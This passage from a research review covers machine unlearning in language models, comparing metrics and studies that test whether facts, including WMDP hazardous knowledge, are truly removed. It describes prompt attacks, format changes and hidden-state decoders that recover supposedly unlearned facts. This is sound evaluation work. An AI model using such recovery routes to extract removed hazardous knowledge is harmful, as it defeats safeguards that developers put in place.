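| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

ROUGE, which was used to score the 2024 plain-question results, is among the less faithful metrics. It also does badly on relearning, because models with low ROUGE scores often recovered the facts suspiciously fast. The truth ratio, on which TOFU's forget quality is based, is the best at separating informed from uninformed models but does even worse than ROUGE on relearning.

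The winning metric, extraction strength, closely resembles the cloze test. It gives the model the question and a growing part of the answer, and records how much of the answer the model needs before it can complete the rest word for word. Models that need less score higher. Its faithfulness of 0.92 is the best available evidence against the objection about hints, because the uninformed models received the same openings and usually still scored lower. This result does not validate the 2024 cloze score, which uses one fixed gap per item and averages probabilities instead of requiring an exact completion.

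*OpenUnlearning* varied the format in which models learned the facts, but none of the twelve metrics uses multiple-choice, analogy or odd-one-out questions. Researchers could use the same 60 models to test those formats too. A format is unsuitable for testing forgetting if its scores do not distinguish the 30 models that learned the facts from the 30 that did not, however many questions an unlearned model answers correctly.

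## Later experiments on format and forgetting

The 2024 experiment used invented authors. In June 2025, Ye and colleagues instead used real people, who appear many times and in many wordings in a model's training data. They found that unlearning facts about these people in one format mostly did not remove the facts in other formats. They named this problem form-dependent bias, meaning that how much a model forgets depends on the form of the text used to unlearn.

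### Two hundred real people

Ye and colleagues chose 200 celebrities, including Stephen King, and two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Both models had already learned about these people in pretraining, so the experiment needed no fine-tuning beforehand. As a result, there is no retain-only model, and each unlearned model can be compared only with the same model before unlearning.

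The benchmark, called ORT, has four formats. The first is plain questions, and the second is sentences with a blank to fill. The third is multiple-choice questions that cover the same facts as the blanks, with a letter as the answer. In the fourth, the model answers the plain questions by spelling out each answer one character at a time, so a word it normally writes as a single token becomes a string of different tokens. In every format, the score is the probability that the model gives to the right answer.

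Two of the four standard methods use question-answer pairs. Refusal training fine-tunes the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the person, and DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains it to prefer such a refusal to its original answer. The other two, gradient ascent and NPO, lower the model's probability of producing ordinary prose about the person. The table shows the percentage by which each method cut Llama-3's probability of giving the right answer. The first number in each cell is for facts the model should forget, and the second is for facts it should keep. The last row shows a new method by Ye and colleagues, described below.

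| Method (Llama-3) | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled-out answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 58 / 48 | 34 / 29 | 6 / 5 | 19 / 14 |
| DPO | 49 / 33 | 27 / 20 | 4 / 1 | 12 / 6 |
| Gradient ascent | 42 / 8 | 49 / 21 | 20 / 8 | 15 / 4 |
| NPO | 47 / 6 | 53 / 21 | 20 / 7 | 17 / 5 |
| Concept redirection | 71 / 3 | 60 / 8 | 24.5 / 3 | 29 / 2 |

Refusal training works best on plain questions, which look like its training examples, less well on fill-in-the-blank questions, and hardly at all on multiple choice. Ye and colleagues call this cross-task transfer failure. Refusal training cut the probability of right answers to plain questions by 58 percent for the facts to be forgotten and by 48 percent for the facts to be kept. This suggests that the model mostly learned to refuse plain questions, whoever they were about, and that multiple-choice questions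 don't trigger the habit. Tests of general knowledge showed the same pattern. Refusal training and DPO barely changed scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA, which are both multiple choice, but clearly lowered them on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answers.

Gradient ascent and NPO are much more selective. Their effect carries over between plain questions and fill-in-the-blank questions, but it weakens when the answer is a multiple-choice letter. The proposed explanation is that these methods suppress particular tokens. Applying them to prose about Stephen King makes "1947" improbable after his name, but nothing in that training makes "A" improbable when option A is 1947. Ye and colleagues call this unseen token generalization failure.

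In both experiments, forgetting was strongest in the format closest to the unlearning text, although their results on blanks seem at odds. The 2024 models unlearned from question-answer pairs and leaked the most in the cloze (fill-in-the-blank) format. The models here unlearned from prose, which a sentence with a blank resembles more than a question does, and gradient ascent on Llama-3 had its largest effect on blanks.

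### How much of the gap is guessing

A multiple-choice score can't fall as far as the others. If each item has four options, a model without the relevant knowledge will give the right letter an average probability of about 25 percent. Llama-3 started at 71.5 percent, so losing all of that knowledge would cut its score by 65 percent, not 100. Refusal training produced 9 percent of that maximum drop and gradient ascent 31 percent. The floor is higher if some wrong options are easy to rule out, as they were in the 2024 items.

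This correction hardly improves the results for refusal training. It matters a good deal for gradient ascent on Llama-3, where guessing must account for part of the gap between the 49 percent cut on blanks and the 20 percent cut on multiple choice. The evidence from Mistral is cleaner because the gaps are too wide for any plausible guessing floor to explain. Gradient ascent cut Mistral's score by 41 percent on blanks and 3 percent on multiple choice, while NPO cut it by 55 percent and 3.5 percent.

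Spelled-out answers avoid this problem because they are hard to guess. On Llama-3, gradient ascent cut correct spelled-out answers by 15 percent, compared with 42 percent when the same questions were answered normally, which supports the token explanation. The format was uninformative on Mistral. NPO cut correct spelled-out answers by 80 percent for the facts to be forgotten and by 72 percent for the facts to be kept, so the model had mostly lost the ability to spell out answers.

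### Redirecting the concept

Questions about a person can take an unlimited number of formats, but the person is the same in all of them, so Ye and colleagues tried to change how the model represents the person. Their method records the model's internal activity at the last token of "Stephen King" in a few sentences, does the same for a replacement such as Donald Trump, and alters one weight matrix so that King's name produces the replacement's representation. A constraint estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia entries limits changes to the matrix's response to other inputs. The edit takes 21 seconds and requires no training.

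Afterwards Llama-3 gave "The Art of the Deal" as King's first novel, and began another answer with "Stephen King (later known as Donald Trump)". On Llama-3 the method beat the other four in every format while doing little harm to other facts. But it reduced multiple-choice accuracy by only 24.5 percent, which is 38 percent of the way to chance if there were four options. The method was designed to work independently of format, and it was still far from doing so. It also has a drawback for privacy, since a person who asks for erasure may not want a model to attribute somebody else's life to them.

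### When multiple choice is the usual test

WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, is usually given as a multiple-choice test, so the question is what open answers would add. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, first posted in October 2025, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) compared twelve unlearning methods on the biosecurity part of WMDP with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For open answers, they used an entailment score, which is the share of responses that a second language model judges to imply the reference answer.

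The NPO and RMU models answered 28 and 27 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing gives 25. But on open answers, the RMU model had an entailment score of 0.16 and the NPO model 0.02, compared with 0.70 for the original model. Two other judges, a larger entailment model and GPT-4o-mini, gave the same ordering.

RMU's higher score does not show that it left eight times as much knowledge behind. In the printed example, the NPO model just repeats a meaningless fragment, which can't imply any answer. Fan and colleagues looked at the scores inside the models and found that NPO had lowered the scores of all four answer letters together, while RMU had mainly changed their order. NPO also did more damage elsewhere, scoring 46 percent on MMLU against RMU's 60. The example also suggests that the prompt for an open answer still lists the four options. If so, a fluent model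 that picked one at random would score about 0.25, so RMU's 0.16 is no sign of knowledge. ELM, which trains a model to answer as a novice would, scored 0.38 and is a better candidate for having left knowledge behind.

The comparison shows that two models can both score near chance on multiple-choice questions even though one has largely stopped producing usable text. Models unlearned with methods related to gradient ascent often had this fault, losing far more on instruction-following and written maths problems than their multiple-choice scores suggested.

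*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain et al. 2025) found little sign that unlearned models generally hide knowledge through the format of their answers. Accuracy computed from the models' scores for the answer letters closely tracked the accuracy of their written answers, with RMU a partial exception.

### How the model learned the facts

All these experiments vary the test or the unlearning method, whereas *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (ICLR 2026) varies how models first learn the facts. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B on facts about invented people, using TOFU and a second set of 862 facts about 100 people. The models learned each fact from either one wording or three paraphrases. The researchers then unlearned chosen facts with gradient ascent or task vectors. The task vector method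 trains a copy of the model heavily on the unwanted facts, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model.

The researchers applied increasingly strong unlearning and tracked how fast the model lost the unwanted facts compared with other facts. The summary score is the area under the resulting curve. A score of 0.5 means the model loses both kinds of fact at the same rate, so the method is not selective.

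Paraphrasing only the facts to be forgotten made them harder to remove, and paraphrasing only the facts to be kept made unlearning easier. When the models learned both sets of facts from paraphrases, unlearning worked better than when they learned each fact from a single wording. The researchers suspect that varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more orderly way, but they did not test this.

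How the facts were arranged in the text mattered more. In one condition, the models learned from paragraphs that mixed several facts about a person, such as birth year, job and relatives, and the researchers then tried to remove one or a few of those facts. The score was close to 0.5 in nearly every case, compared with about 0.6 or more when the same facts were learned separately. Removing everything in a paragraph worked better, and so did removing single facts when each had its own sentence.

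The 2026 study covers only part of what was proposed in 2024. One proposal was to teach a model facts in several formats and unlearn them in one. The 2026 study used several wordings, but on TOFU every wording was still a question with an answer, and the main measure was the probability of completing a new wording. It does not show whether a model trained on multiple-choice questions about these facts would keep them after unlearning from plain questions.

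The paragraph experiments come closer to the other proposal, learning in one format and unlearning in another, because the models were trained on paragraphs and the researchers unlearned from statements of single facts. Separating facts that the model had learned together was probably a bigger obstacle than the mismatch in format. Unlearning worked better when the researchers removed whole paragraphs, even though the mismatch was the same. Most facts about real people also appear alongside other facts in pretraining data.

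### Reworded questions as a routine test

By 2026, researchers proposing a new unlearning method had begun to report results on reworded questions alongside the standard scores. Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, did so for a method that acts on the model components most active on the unwanted facts, on their internal representations and on the output probabilities. They took the 400 questions in TOFU's 10 percent forget set and asked for each fact in five ways:

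- the original question
- a paraphrase
- an indirect request to describe the author
- a prompt with partial clues
- an outright request to reproduce or reconstruct the answer

Three of the five types have several templates, which brings the total to 4,400 responses per model. The table gives averages over the five types, and its last column covers only the outright requests.

| Model | Exact answer recovered | ROUGE, all types | ROUGE, outright requests |
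|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 9.27% | 0.445 | 0.589 |
| Retain-only | 0.32% | 0.304 | 0.360 |
| SimNPO (a simpler NPO) | 5.38% | 0.414 | 0.530 |
| RMU | 0.62% | 0.288 | 0.330 |
| NPO | 0.00% | 0.268 | 0.311 |
| Cascade | 0.10% | 0.043 | 0.070 |

Exact recovery is an insensitive measure, since even the fine-tuned model, which had not undergone unlearning, achieved it only 9 percent of the time. Yu and colleagues therefore point to ROUGE and interpret NPO's score of 0.268 as partial recovery that the exact measure misses. But the retain-only model scores 0.304, so NPO's score is what one would expect from a model that never learned the material. SimNPO is the only unlearned model in the table that clearly still leaks it. Cascade's score of 0.043 is odd because it is far lower than lack of knowledge alone would produce.

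All five types of query require free-text answers, so none tests whether suppressing an answer also suppresses its multiple-choice letter. The clue prompts are also weaker than the 2024 cloze items, because some cut off the end of the question and none supplies the beginning of the answer.

The paper does report a retain-only baseline for extraction strength, the cloze-like metric that did best in the *OpenUnlearning* tests. For Llama-3.2-3B, extraction strength was 0.890 after fine-tuning and 0.065 in the retain-only model. A version of refusal training lowered ROUGE on plain questions to 0.034 but left extraction strength at 0.711, so 78 percent of the fine-tuned model's excess over the retain-only model remained. For Cascade, the remaining share was 14 percent on Llama-3.2-3B and 52 percent on Qwen3-4B, although ROUGE on plain questions was below 0.05 on both. The main 2024 finding thus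 appears again with newer models and methods, and with the baseline that the 2024 experiment lacked.

On Llama-3.2-3B, AltPO (alternate preference optimisation) came close to the retain-only model on both ROUGE (0.362 against 0.386) and extraction strength (0.059 against 0.065), and the model lost little general ability. This result did not hold on the 5 percent forget set, where AltPO left extraction strength at 0.214, against 0.061 for the retain-only model.

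### Evidence that a change of format misses

Most of the test questions described so far name the person or give a description taken from the original question. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu 2026) removes the name. Each item gives one fact about "the subject", and the model must choose which of several other facts belongs to the same person, for example linking the Hyperloop to Neuralink. This detects associations between facts that survive when the link from the name is weakened. After Elon Musk was unlearned from Qwen3-8B, the model still got 58 to 69 percent of the items right, all of which it had answered correctly before, and its written reasoning named Musk about nine times in ten. This shows little about two of the three methods, because they had barely weakened the model's answers to direct questions about Musk. The third, NPO, is a better test because it cut ROUGE on direct questions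 from 0.311 to 0.112, and the model still got 65 percent of the indirect items right. Llama-3-8B dropped to between 35 and 40 percent, but it also lost roughly half or more of its accuracy on related people it should have kept. The main experiment has only one target, but in a smaller follow-up with NPO, Qwen3-8B got 60 to 90 percent right for little-known people without ever naming them. Maharjan and Liu did not test concept redirection, which acts on the tokens of the name and would have nothing to act on in a question that leaves the name out.

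Every test of this kind still depends on what the model writes or which option it picks. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) examine the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. For each layer, they train a small decoder on part of the forget set to turn hidden states into answers, then test it on held-out questions. In one example from a benchmark of news articles, the question is what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO answered 2004 and 2000, but decoders reading a layer near the end produced the correct year, 2005, from both. The decoders can detect information that the model's final step ignores and that a change of format might therefore never reveal. Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that this is possible, because the output step can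 be insensitive to a direction in the hidden states that still carries the fact. Like cloze scores, these results need careful interpretation, because a decoder trained on some of the forgotten answers may learn what such answers usually look like. The fair comparison is with a decoder trained the same way on a retain-only model. The test also requires access to the model's internals, which a developer or auditor may have but an ordinary user does not.
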